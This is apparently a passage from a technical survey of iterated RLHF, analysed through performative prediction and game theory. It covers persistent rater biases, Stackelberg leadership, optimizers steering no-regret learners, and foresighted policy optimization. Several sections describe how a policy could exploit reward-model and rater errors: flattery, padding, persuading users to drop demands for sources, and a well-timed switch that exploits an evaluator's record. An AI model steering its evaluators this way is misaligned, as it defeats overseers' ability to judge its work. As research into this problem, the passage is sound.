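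Pooling can slow convergence when *e* is positive. With *e* = 0.5 and only the latest labels, the distance from the stable credit of 2 halves every round. With pooled labels, it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so the number of rounds must quadruple to halve the distance. With *e* = 1.2, where the raters' growing taste for the cue outpaces the reward model, pooling slows the growth of the credit but doesn't stop it.

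A penalty on large predictions can also stabilize the loop. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that a penalty of weight δ divides the refitted value by 1 + δ, so retraining converges whenever |e| < 1 + δ. In the second loop, δ = 0.5 is enough, and the credit settles at 0.37, lower than the 0.455 that would be stable without the penalty.

Hardt also shows how to find the unpenalized stable point without waiting for convergence. The ratio of two successive changes equals *e*. In the second loop the credit changes by +1 and then by −1.2, so *e* = −1.2 and the stable credit must be 1/2.2. In principle, a developer could make this estimate from three successive reward models even while the loop was diverging. The method assumes that raters respond the same way in every round, and with real labels the noise in each fit would make the estimate less precise.

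### Stability on average

The pooled loop converges partly because its raters respond so regularly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a more general result that makes no assumption about how the data respond to the model. The method deploys each model from any no-regret learner in turn and keeps all T of them. A random draw from this collection is performatively stable up to an error of the learner's total regret divided by T. This means that no single replacement would have had a much lower average loss on the data that the collection produced.

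The proof relies on the fact that no-regret guarantees hold even against an adversary who picks the data after seeing the model. A policy that adapts to the reward model is no harder to handle than such an adversary. Refitting on all past data is a no-regret method when the loss is strongly convex, and the error then falls about as fast as (log T)/T. In the example where retraining alternates between 1 and 0, refitting on all past data moves the prediction toward one half, even though no single stable model exists.

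This fairly closely matches fitting reward models to pooled labels, with two gaps. The loss must be convex, which covers a reward model that adds up fixed features of a response but not a deep network whose features also change in training. The guarantee also applies to a random draw from all past reward models, while developers normally use the newest. Finding a single stable model can be much harder. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that this task is PPAD-complete when the ratio εL/γ is sufficiently above one. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game is in the same class, and no efficient method for it is known.

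### Stable is not the same as optimal

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, but a different model might produce other data and have a lower loss there. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if its loss on its own data is the lowest that any model achieves on its own data.

A coin whose bias depends on the prediction illustrates the difference between the value where retraining settles and the value that minimizes error. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and heads then comes up with probability ½ + μX + εθX. Retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so the stable value is μ/(1 − ε). Minimizing the squared error while accounting for the prediction's effect on the coin gives μ/(1 − 2ε).

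With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the stable value of θ is 0.267 and the optimal value is 0.4. When X is +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 77%, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal model predicts 90%, but heads comes up only 80% of the time. Its loss is still lower, at 0.170 against 0.179, because its higher θ makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

The optimal reward model, meaning the one with the lowest loss on the data it produces, may not be one a developer would want. It might lead the policy toward answers whose ratings are easy to predict, whether or not the answers are good. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data change little in response to the model and the loss curves strongly. Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that checking stability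 requires only one model and the data it produces, while confirming optimality requires comparing every possible model on the data each would produce.

Wolf and colleagues infer that a performatively stable reward model would not be overoptimized, since it remains the best fit to the raters' judgments after the policy has trained against it. This inference depends on the reward model being able to represent what the raters want. If it can't, the best available fit may still be poor, as in the flattery game, where the evaluator could penalize only one exploit at a time. The inference also doesn't establish whether the raters are right, because it only compares the reward model with their judgments.

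### Why rater error survives

A policy can change the reward model's data by changing which responses appear or how raters judge them. Hardt shows that changing which responses appear does not affect the best fit if the model is flexible enough to fit each case separately and every case keeps some chance of appearing. The best score for a response then depends only on how raters judge it. With unlimited labels, a single refit would remove all reward model error, and further rounds would change nothing if the raters never changed.

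Repeated retraining would not correct rater error. Suppose a plain answer is truly better than a flattering one by 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale, but flattery adds 1 to the raters' approval. The flattering answer then leads by 0.5 in approval, and raters choose it in 62% of such pairs. The refitted reward model scores it 0.5 higher, and policy training makes it more common. When raters compare such pairs again, they still choose the flattering answer 62% of the time. The reward model already predicts this rate, so refitting it to the new labels leaves it unchanged.

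Suppose a developer installed a reward model that scored true quality. It would predict that raters choose the flattering answer in only 38% of pairs, when they actually choose it in 62%. Its average loss on their labels would be 0.79, against 0.66 for the biased model, so the next refit would bring the bias back and the accurate model would not be a stable point of the loop. Collecting more labels would only measure the 62% more precisely, and pooling old labels would add evidence of the same preference. Experimenters who deliberately mislead raters can test this argument, since they know the true answers.

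Hardt's main result leads to the same conclusion, though he reads it more hopefully. He calls the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model a *stable signal*, and proves that suitably regularized retraining converges to the direction of that signal even when the model's own influence is much stronger. He suggests that if clicks on a platform reflect 90% display ranking and 10% item quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality. But the proof uses only the signal's independence from the model, and a preference for long answers that raters had before training began is also independent of the model. In feedback training, the stable signal would be true quality plus every constant bias, and retraining would recover their sum.

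One of Hardt's corollaries covers labels that follow the logistic formula, which makes his theory the closest of these to reward-model retraining. It still assumes unlimited data, an exact fit in each round, and raters whose log-odds shift linearly with the reward model's scores. It represents the policy only through that shift.

Hardt also lets the strength of the feedback vary from case to case, and this can change which biases dominate. Suppose padding and flattery both start with an unearned credit of 1. Raters tire of padding (e = −0.5) but warm to flattery (e = 0.5). Padding's credit settles at 0.667 and flattery's at 2, so flattery ends up counting three times as much as padding, although they started equal.

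### Training on selected outputs

A separate body of theory studies models that train on their own outputs. Each model produces several candidates, someone picks the one they prefer, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. This is simpler than RLHF because there is no reward model to refit. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that when a fixed reward governs the picks, repeating this procedure maximizes the expected reward.

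When each pick comes from a very large pool, one round multiplies the probability of every output by the exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the KL-penalized policy update from before, with β = 1 and the reference reset every round. Small preferences therefore compound over rounds. The WebGPT raters' slight preference for longer answers implies a score gap of 0.23, which would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 1.26 in one round and about 100 in twenty.

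Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, add a second group of people. An Owner, the developer, selects outputs for training. A Public, the users, then selects which of the new model's outputs survive into the shared data. Each side has a fixed reward function, and the outcome depends on how far their favorite outputs overlap:

- If the two sides have the same favorites, everything else disappears exponentially fast. Variety survives only among those favorites, in the proportions that the first model gave them.
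- If their favorites overlap in part, only the outputs that both sides rate highest survive.
- If they have no favorites in common, the Owner's favorites survive, and among those the ones that the Public likes best.

They also prove that when the two sides' favorites differ, no procedure of this kind can at once keep each side's separate favorites in circulation, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same outcome from every starting model.

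The third regime looks the least secure. If both selections used very large pools and fed fully into the next round, each round would multiply probabilities by the exponential of the sum of the two rewards, so the order of selection would not matter. The loop would converge on the outputs with the highest combined reward, which might be neither side's favorites. The supporting experiment, which trained GPT-2 models on sentences selected for word count, is also hard to interpret. Its setup gives the Owner's preferred length in the third regime as one to three words, but its results describe a range of three to four, and the average length settled at around four.

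The first regime bears most directly on rater error. If developers and users both like flattering answers best, the theorem predicts that their agreement will eventually eliminate all other answers. But Falahati and colleagues' model has no reward model error, because the selectors' true preferences act directly in every round. It describes how a policy behaves under constant preferences and doesn't address whether refitting a reward model would converge.

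These results also concern one model in isolation. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* studies several models that train on each other's outputs, and finds that human selection for one model can weaken or even reverse that model's alignment. A similar effect could occur when developers train on responses or labels from other companies' models, though the analysis does not cover reward models.

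Falahati and colleagues list their assumption of fixed preferences as a limitation. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences drift toward whatever the model currently produces. If the model trains only on selected outputs, the loop can settle on any single output, so that the model produces nothing else and users have come to prefer it. The result depends on the starting conditions, and an output takes over completely if it is dominant enough at the start and users' preferences are close enough to it. The loop can therefore create a rater bias that nobody had at the beginning.

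Wei and colleagues prove that mixing enough fixed reference data into every round makes the model and the users' preferences converge to the same equilibrium from any starting point. This may take a lot of reference data. Their bound on how strongly one round of selection can magnify a difference between two models is never below 6, so a convergence proof that relies on this bound works only if selected outputs make up less than a sixth of the training data. Real loops may settle with far less reference data. The reference data also pull the model toward whatever they contain, so if they contain flattery, the equilibrium will retain some of it.

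## Learning speed and the exploitation of slow learners

The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that the data adapt fully to each model before the next refit. In a real loop, adaptation takes time, and developers decide how much time each side gets to adapt before the other moves. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) show in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the relative speeds at which the two sides adapt can determine which side has to anticipate the other.

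### The slower side leads

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player (the *leader*) commits to a strategy, and the other (the *follower*) then plays its best response. A leader that understands the game judges each strategy by what it will earn once the follower responds. The most it can earn this way is its *Stackelberg value*.

Zrnic and colleagues apply the idea to models that make decisions about people, who then change their data to get a better result. Earlier work treated the decision-maker as the leader because it assumed that people respond instantly. Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn at their own pace. They divide time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower side updates once, and the faster side then updates τ times.

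The running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past the current version. If the filter retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week, getting past the current version helps them little, because the filter will adapt to the new emails long before the week is over. The clicks they get depend on the filter that results from their own emails, so it is the spammers who have to anticipate how the other side will adapt.

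When τ is large enough, the faster side gets close to its best response within every epoch, and play approaches the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. But the theorem also requires the slower side to use its position as leader, by learning from outcomes after the faster side has responded. A slow decision-maker has to try small changes to its model, wait for people to adapt, and move in the direction that lowers its loss after they have adapted. Slow agents likewise have to learn from their payoffs after the decision-maker has responded.

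### When both sides prefer the reverse order

Zrnic and colleagues also found that letting the agents lead can help everyone. Suppose a model predicts an outcome from a single feature with mean zero and variance one, and that before anyone games the model the outcome equals the feature plus noise. The prediction is θ times the feature. Agents want high predictions, and all of them can raise the feature by the same amount *m*, up to a limit of 2, without changing the outcome. Their gain is mθ. The model's squared error, halved and with the unavoidable noise removed, is

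½[(1 − θ)² + m²θ²]

which is smallest at θ = 1/(1 + m²).

If the decision-maker leads, agents face a fixed θ. Every increase in *m* adds to their gain, so they raise *m* to its limit of 2. The decision-maker expects this and gives the feature a weight of only 0.2. If the agents lead, they know that the weight will fall as *m* rises. Their gain is then *m*/(1 + *m*²), which peaks at *m* = 1, so they stop there and the decision-maker gives the feature a weight of 0.5.

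| | Decision-maker leads | Agents lead |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the feature, m | 2 | 1 |
| Weight on the feature, θ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Agents' gain | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Avoidable error | 0.4 | 0.25 |

In this setup, the two orders give the same result when the limit on *m* is 1 or less. When the limit is above 1, both sides do strictly better if the agents lead. For logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead, and their simulations include cases where both do better.

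The example depends on a model that can't subtract the average shift. A Bradley-Terry reward model in effect does subtract it, since equal padding in both answers of a pair cancels out. The benefit also depends on agents who foresee the decision-maker's response. Agents who simply raise the feature whenever θ is positive will raise it to 2 however often the decision-maker retrains, and both sides then get the worse result.

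### Which side leads in feedback training

When the reward model stays fixed for thousands of PPO steps per round, as it did for Wolf and colleagues, the evaluator leads and the policy follows. In the flattery game, a leading evaluator should spread its penalties evenly, because committing to a single penalty lets the policy exploit whatever is unpenalized for the whole round.

To lead well, developers would have to choose a reward model based on the policy it will produce. In performative prediction terms, they would need the performatively optimal model. Ordinary refitting only lowers prediction error on labels that raters have already given. The evaluator therefore leads without any account of how the policy will respond, which is probably the worst available arrangement for it.

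When the reward model is retrained almost continuously, the policy leads and the reward model adjusts to each change before the policy has moved much further. A new kind of padding therefore raises the reward only briefly. Few training loops retrain nearly this often. Even the early experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* averaged about 100,000 episodes between reward model fits.

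Raters also learn, usually more slowly than the policy or the reward model. Faster retraining can therefore shorten how long a policy exploits the reward model's errors, but not how long it exploits the raters' errors.

### Why papers on RLHF disagree about the order

Several papers treat RLHF as a Stackelberg game, but they disagree about which player leads. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* makes the policy the leader. It gives the example of a suitable schedule in which developers train the reward model close to convergence between policy updates, so that the reward model adapts to each update before the next one.

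Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) make the opposite choice in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*. The leader designs a reward and the follower returns an optimal policy for it, so their algorithm solves for a nearly optimal policy at every reward update. They also remark that reward learning and policy training may run asynchronously in the original version of deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, in which case neither side consistently moves first.

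*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also has the reward model move first, but only once rather than in a loop. The policy immediately responds optimally, subject to a KL penalty. Suppose the starting model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values them at 1 and 2. With β = 1, a reward model that assigns these values produces neutral answers only 23% of the time. A designer who anticipates the KL penalty's pull toward the starting model can assign 0 and 3 instead, which raises the share to 69%. If scores must lie between zero and some maximum, the best reward model gives the maximum to responses above a certain threshold of true value and zero to those below it.

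An evaluator that really led would thus exaggerate its preferences on purpose. This would help if the raters were right. If they liked flattery, it would produce more flattery than an honest report of their taste.

Wang, Lin and colleagues classify *PARL* (2023), an earlier framework that models how alignment depends on data from the policy, as one in which the reward model is the leader. They object that its algorithm needs second derivatives of the policy, which are impractical to obtain for a language model. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) also uses the terms leader and follower, but for two policies, one of which revises the other's answers.

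Choosing which player leads and which follows is partly a choice of how quickly each one learns. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which pairs a policy with a learned model of its environment, analyzes both orders. In each, the follower has to learn very quickly and the leader slowly.

Iterated RLHF can fit either description, depending on what counts as an update. If a whole round of PPO counts as one update, the reward model catches up after each round, so the policy leads. If every PPO step counts, the evaluator leads. The spam example suggests deciding by which evaluator supplies the scores that train the policy. In iterated RLHF, the frozen reward model supplies them, so PPO trains the policy to respond to that model rather than anticipate the next one.

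### Steering a learner through its record

A player that knows how its opponent learns could plan around that learning as well as respond to it. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a repeated game between an *optimizer*, which plans ahead, and a *learner*, which follows a no-regret rule.

Against a no-regret learner, the optimizer can secure an average payoff arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value, provided that none of the learner's actions is matched or beaten by some mixture of its others whatever the optimizer plays. The optimizer plays the Stackelberg leader's strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. Any other action adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can deviate from that response in only a vanishing share of rounds.

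The optimizer can earn more against some learners. Over T rounds, a learner is *γ-mean-based* if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total past payoff trails another's by more than γT. It is *mean-based* if γ goes to zero as T grows. Such a learner nearly always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Multiplicative weights and several other standard no-regret rules are mean-based. A reward model fitted to pooled labels is similar, since its scores depend on all the labels together, regardless of when raters gave them.

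Deng and colleagues prove the point with a small game. Each cell below gives the optimizer's payoff and then the learner's. The learner's payoff of 0.01 is √γ with γ = 0.0001.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero. The optimizer gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the optimizer loses 2 per round. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no column gives it a positive average.

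Suppose the optimizer plays Top for the first half of 10,000 rounds and Bottom for the second half, against a learner that always plays the column with the best record, with ties going to Left at the start and to Right later.

| After round | Left's record | Mid's record | Right's record | Optimizer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | −5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,050 | 0 | −4,950 | 0 | 0 |
| 7,500 | −2,450 | −2,500 | 0 | 4,900 |
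| 10,000 | −4,950 | 0 | 0 | 9,900 |

During the first half, the optimizer plays Top and the learner plays Left, so the optimizer earns nothing. Each round of Top also subtracts 1 from Mid's cumulative payoff. Once the optimizer switches to Bottom, Left loses its small lead within 50 rounds. Mid is the best response to Bottom, but its cumulative payoff doesn't recover until the last round, so the learner plays Right and the optimizer earns 2 each time. The optimizer's total approaches T as the game gets longer.

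In feedback training, Mid could stand for a strict check on some exploit. While the policy gives plain answers, the check produces only false alarms. When the policy starts using the exploit, the earlier false alarms still outweigh the new catches.

### Swap regret as a defense

The learner in this example has no regret in the usual sense. Its payoffs add up to zero, and it could not have earned more by playing any single column for all 10,000 rounds. But in the 4,950 rounds when it played Right, playing Mid instead would have earned it 4,950.

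*Swap regret* measures this kind of loss. It is the most a learner could have gained by picking one replacement for each of its actions and using it in every round where it played that action. Deng and colleagues prove that if swap regret per round goes to zero, the optimizer can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. This is because each action the learner plays must be close to a best response to the optimizer's average play over the rounds where the learner used that action, and by definition the optimizer can't earn more than its Stackelberg value against a best response. Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret rule into one whose swap regret per round also goes to zero.

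A developer could borrow the idea by grouping labels by the reward model in use when raters gave them, then checking for each group whether another reward model would have fitted it much better. A good fit to all the labels together can hide a poor fit to one group. Neural networks allow far too many alternative reward models to test them all, so the check would be partial.

The optimizer also can't beat its Stackelberg value in the long run if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. The flattery game meets both conditions, so the policy can't average more than one half in the long run against a no-regret evaluator, however well it plans. Gains from steering require a game in which the evaluator has at least three actions and the two sides' interests partly overlap.

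Even the basic guarantee can fail when the optimizer faces several learners. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, describes a game in which two no-regret learners settle on a pair of actions that gives the optimizer 0 per round, although another pair would suit the learners equally well and give the optimizer 1. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee for learners with no internal regret, which is closely related to swap regret. In feedback training, the evaluator is rarely a single learner. Raters and the reward model adapt separately, and a policy that could steer either one alone might not be able to steer both together.

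### How hard the best strategy is to find

Planning against a learner can also take too much computation. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) studies an optimizer that knows the learner's payoffs and exact rule. It shows that, in games that are not zero-sum, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimizer's best total payoff against fictitious play unless P = NP. (Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would make every problem with easily checked solutions easy to solve.) The proof relies on the difficulty of distinguishing a best total of T from one of at most T − 1, so it does not rule out efficient algorithms that fall short of the best total by 1 or more.

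*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proved a much stronger result for multiplicative weights. The unavoidable shortfall against this learner grows in proportion to T, even when the learner changes very slowly, with a learning rate as small as 1/T^0.99. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this result to a broad class of mean-based learners and to optimizers that may randomize.

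These results offer limited reassurance because they concern worst-case games and near-optimal strategies. In the game of Deng and colleagues, the profitable scheme takes only one well-timed switch, and a policy could come across a similar one without solving any hard problem.

The problem is easier in zero-sum games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that an optimizer that plays its best response to the learner's current strategy each round earns within the learner's regret bound of the best possible plan. The average benefit of planning against a no-regret evaluator therefore approaches zero.

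The optimizer's gain above the value of such a game depends on the learner's speed. In continuous time, Assos and colleagues bound the total gain against multiplicative weights by ln(m)/η, where *m* is the number of the learner's actions and η is its learning rate. For an evaluator with ten possible penalties and η = 0.1, the bound is about 23 rounds' worth of undetected exploits. At η = 0.01 it rises to about 230, because a slower evaluator takes longer to abandon penalties that don't work.

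Learning in discrete rounds can add up to η/2 per round to the evaluator's loss, and this effect is worse for fast learners. In the flattery game with η = 0.1, if the evaluator starts with even penalties and the policy flatters once, the chance of a penalty on flattery rises to 52.5%. The policy then does best with false precision, which makes the chances even again. By alternating, it averages 0.5125 per round, slightly above the game's value of 0.5. Over 10,000 rounds with ten penalties to choose from, the sum of the two bounds is lowest at a learning rate of about 0.02, where it is roughly 215, or 0.02 per round. An evaluator in a zero-sum game therefore has good reason to avoid learning very slowly or very fast, but loses little at a moderate rate.

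### Patience and reputation

Economists had reached a related result without assuming any particular learning rule. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) considers a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once but sees all earlier play. The opponents think there is a small chance that the long-lived player is committed to always taking the action a Stackelberg leader would choose. If the long-lived player is patient enough, its payoff in any equilibrium is at least close to what that commitment would earn.

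The proof limits how many times opponents can be surprised. Suppose opponents initially assign a 1% probability to the committed type, and respond as the long-lived player wants whenever they think the committed action is at least 50% likely. Each time they see that action after thinking it less than 50% likely, their belief in the committed type at least doubles. Six doublings take 1% to 64%, and a seventh would exceed 100%, so a player who imitates the committed type can surprise them at most six times.

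A player must accept lower payoffs in those six rounds to build a reputation, and only a patient player will do so. If each round counts 99% as much as the one before, the first six rounds make up about 6% of the game's total value. If each counts only half as much, they make up about 98%.

Human raters could take the role of the opponents if they know which model they are judging and remember its earlier answers. They might check less after a long run of accurate answers. The model could benefit from that trust honestly or later abuse it, but either way it would have to give weight to reward from later rounds.

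### A policy trained one round at a time

In standard iterated RLHF, the policy is *myopic*. Its answers affect later reward models through the labels, but its objective does not reward it for making those models assign higher scores.

In the game of Deng and colleagues, Bottom gives the optimizer at least as high a payoff as Top in every column, so a player that maximizes only the current round's payoff never has a reason to choose Top. If this player chooses Bottom from the start, the learner settles on Mid almost immediately, and the player loses 2 per round. Over 10,000 rounds its total payoff is near −20,000, while the planner gains 9,900.

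In zero-sum games, by contrast, a myopic policy does almost as well as a far-sighted one. Responding to the current evaluator is close to the best plan, and PPO trains the policy to do that. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect a policy to exploit a stale reward model within a round, and to change exploits when the reward model changes. It gives much weaker reason to expect the policy to behave well for several rounds to make the evaluator easier to exploit later.

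A policy that is myopic between rounds can still plan within a conversation. If a rater judges a whole exchange at the end, training credits early turns for their effect on that judgment. A policy might learn to ask a user early on whether sources are really necessary, and then earn approval for an answer without any. The policy is then the patient player and the user the slow learner within a single episode, and ordinary training can reward the strategy. A policy that had acquired longer-term aims in some other way could also act on them across rounds, although iterated RLHF would not reward it for doing so.

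Selection outside the training loop could restore the missing incentive to influence later rounds. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built a simple environment in which one action gives more immediate reward but lowers the next round's reward, and trained learners that valued only immediate reward. When they added population-based training, which periodically copies the better-performing learners over the worse ones, some learners began to give up immediate reward to improve later rounds. This outer procedure compared results over a longer period than any single update did, so it favored learners whose earlier actions had improved their later circumstances. Developers do something similar if they run several feedback loops side by side and keep the one with the highest approval after many rounds. That pressure is probably weak,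 since a choice among a few runs carries far less information than millions of gradient updates. Krueger and colleagues also proposed rotating learners among copies of the environment so that none of them inherits the effects of its own past actions. In feedback training, this would mean scoring each policy with reward models fitted to other policies' outputs, which would sacrifice the up-to-date labels that iteration was meant to supply.

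## How a policy that does not plan shapes the next reward model

Even a policy that does not plan ahead affects later reward models, because they are trained on labels of its answers. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan derive the term that policy training omits when it ignores this effect, and argue that the omission makes iterated training go wrong. They treat the policy as the Stackelberg leader.

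### The policy gradient and the missing term

Let *a* stand for the policy's parameters and *w* for the reward model's. The policy's objective, J(a, w), is its average score minus the KL penalty. The reward model's loss, L(a, w), is its average prediction error on the policy's labeled answers, usually with a small penalty on large weights. The loss depends on *a* because the policy produces the answers.

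Write w\*(a) for the weights that minimize the loss when the policy is *a*. A policy that took refitting into account would maximize

F(a) = J(a, w\*(a))

Changing *a* affects F in two ways. It changes which answers the policy gives, and it changes the weights that will score them. By the chain rule,

dF/da = ∂J/∂a + (∂J/∂w)(dw\*/da)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the *steering term*, multiplies the effect of the reward model's weights on the average score by the effect of the policy on those weights.

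The remaining unknown is dw\*/da. At the refitted weights the slope of the loss in *w* is zero, and it has to stay zero as *a* changes, so

(∂²L/∂w²)(dw\*/da) + ∂²L/∂w∂a = 0

dw\*/da = −(∂²L/∂w²)⁻¹ ∂²L/∂w∂a

The inverted quantity is the curvature of the loss. A small change in the policy's answers can therefore move the reward model's weights a long way where the curvature is low, but the policy can barely move them where it is high, because the labels there tightly constrain the weights.

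A reward model with a single weight illustrates both terms. Suppose an answer's length is *a*, measured in hundreds of words, and its quality is 2*a* − *a*², which rises to 1 at 100 words and falls back to zero at 200. Raters grade each answer accurately, but the reward model can only score it as *wa*, its length times a weight *w*. If every answer has length *a*, refitting sets *wa* equal to 2*a* − *a*², so *w* = 2 − *a*. Without a KL penalty, the ordinary gradient is *w*. The steering term is *a* times −1, because the average score rises by *a* per unit of weight and the weight falls by 1 per additional hundred words.

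| Length, a | True quality | Weight after refitting | Ordinary gradient | Steering term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

A policy that follows the ordinary gradient in small steps keeps lengthening its answers until they reach 200 words and have no value. With the steering term, it stops at 100 words, the best length. In every row, the reward model scores the current answers exactly right but misjudges slightly longer ones, and each refit corrects that error only after the policy has started producing those longer answers.

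### Influence functions and the effective reward

Gauthier and colleagues use *influence functions*, a tool from robust statistics, to calculate what each of a language model's answers contributes to the steering term. The influence of an answer is the rate at which the refitted weights change when the training data contain slightly more of that answer. It equals the negative slope of the reward model's error on that answer, divided by the curvature of the whole loss. Under squared error, an answer that the reward model already scores correctly has no influence, while an overrated answer moves the weights in the direction that lowers its score.

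With this tool Gauthier and colleagues prove that the steering term has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient. The full gradient is the one that policy training would follow, with the usual KL penalty, if each answer earned

effective reward = current score + ḡ · (influence of the answer)

Here ḡ is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, averaged over all the policy's answers. The dot product therefore measures how much the average score will rise or fall after the reward model trains on this answer.

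In the length example, suppose answers currently run to 100 words, so the weight is 1, and the policy tries a few other lengths:

| Length of one answer | Current score | True quality | Steering term | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | +0.125 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −1.125 | 0.375 |

The current score favors the longest answer, while the effective reward favors the one that is actually best.

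Gauthier and colleagues extend the result to pairwise comparisons, where overrating is the predicted rate at which raters prefer one answer to another minus the actual rate. If the reward model predicts that raters will choose a new answer over a reference answer 73% of the time, and they choose it 55% of the time, the overrating is 0.18.

### What alignment collapse means

Gauthier and colleagues use the term *alignment collapse* for when a myopic policy fails to reach the equilibrium that a far-sighted leader would choose. In their account, the policy moves toward answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the errors.

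A simulation with a linear reward model gives one mechanism by which accurate labels can reinforce an error, even though raters mark down the overrated answers they see. A response is a list of 50 numbers, only three of which affect its true quality. The reward model has one weight per number, and the weights on the irrelevant numbers start at small random values. Gauthier and colleagues prove that in an idealized version, where the policy responds optimally to each reward model, the response stays proportional to the weights. The reward model therefore receives data only along that one direction, so each update multiplies every weight by the same factor. The irrelevant weights never shrink relative to the useful ones, regardless of the number of labels.

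This loop provably converges under some conditions on step size and starting point, but it goes past the best response along its line and stops at a worse one. Collapse here therefore means settling at a stable, low-quality point, and no exploit disappears or returns along the way.

The KL penalty affects how bad the stable point is. If the length example includes a cost of (β/2)a², which plays a similar role, the myopic policy stops at 2/(1 + β) and the far-sighted one at 2/(2 + β). With β = 0.2, the myopic policy stops at about 167 words and the far-sighted one at about 91, so foresight is clearly better. With β = 1, the myopic policy stops at exactly 100 words and the far-sighted one at about 67. A developer who has already tuned the penalty to offset overoptimization may therefore make answers worse by adding foresight.

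The derivation assumes smooth functions, a bounded space of prompts and responses, and a policy that gives every response some probability. Its most demanding assumption is a strongly convex reward-model loss, which guarantees a single minimum that shifts smoothly as the policy changes. Without strong convexity, the refitted reward model could jump from one minimum to another, and dw\*/da might not exist. Neural reward models generally don't have strongly convex losses. Gauthier and colleagues checked one of their simulations at 81 points during training and found negative curvature in some direction at each one.

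### Foresighted policy optimization

The proposed remedy, *foresighted policy optimization* (FPO), adds the steering term back to the policy's objective. Computing it exactly would require inverting a matrix with a row for every weight in the reward model, so Gauthier and colleagues simplify. They treat the curvature as equal in all directions, use the current weights in place of the refitted ones, and count only the effect of training on an answer on that answer's own score. Under squared error the result is

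corrected score = r − κ‖∇r‖²(r − U)

Here *r* is the reward model's score, U is the true quality, and κ sets the strength of the correction. The factor ‖∇r‖², the squared length of the score's gradient, measures how much one training step on the answer would change its score. For a given ‖∇r‖², the correction lowers an answer's reward in proportion to how much the reward model overrates it, and raises the reward if the answer is underrated.

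Developers don't know U. In a simulation, the experimenter can get it from an *oracle*, a stand-in for the raters that can be queried at will. When no oracle is available, Gauthier and colleagues estimate the overrating from two successive checkpoints of the reward model. If the latest update reduced an answer's lead over a reference answer, the reward model was probably overrating that answer, so the correction lowers the answer's score. They call this the *lookahead* version. It resembles the optimistic learning rules that stop cycling in zero-sum games.

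An earlier version of the paper used a cruder substitute that penalized ‖∇r‖² alone. That substitute treats every answer whose score is sensitive to training as if the reward model overrated it.

### Results in simulation

The main simulation uses ten-dimensional responses whose true quality peaks sharply at one point. The reward model is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 steps, and the reward model then trains on a buffer of the 50 most recent samples. Under standard training, the policy at first moved toward the peak and then drifted away. With the oracle version of FPO, it converged to the peak. The pattern held over five random seeds.

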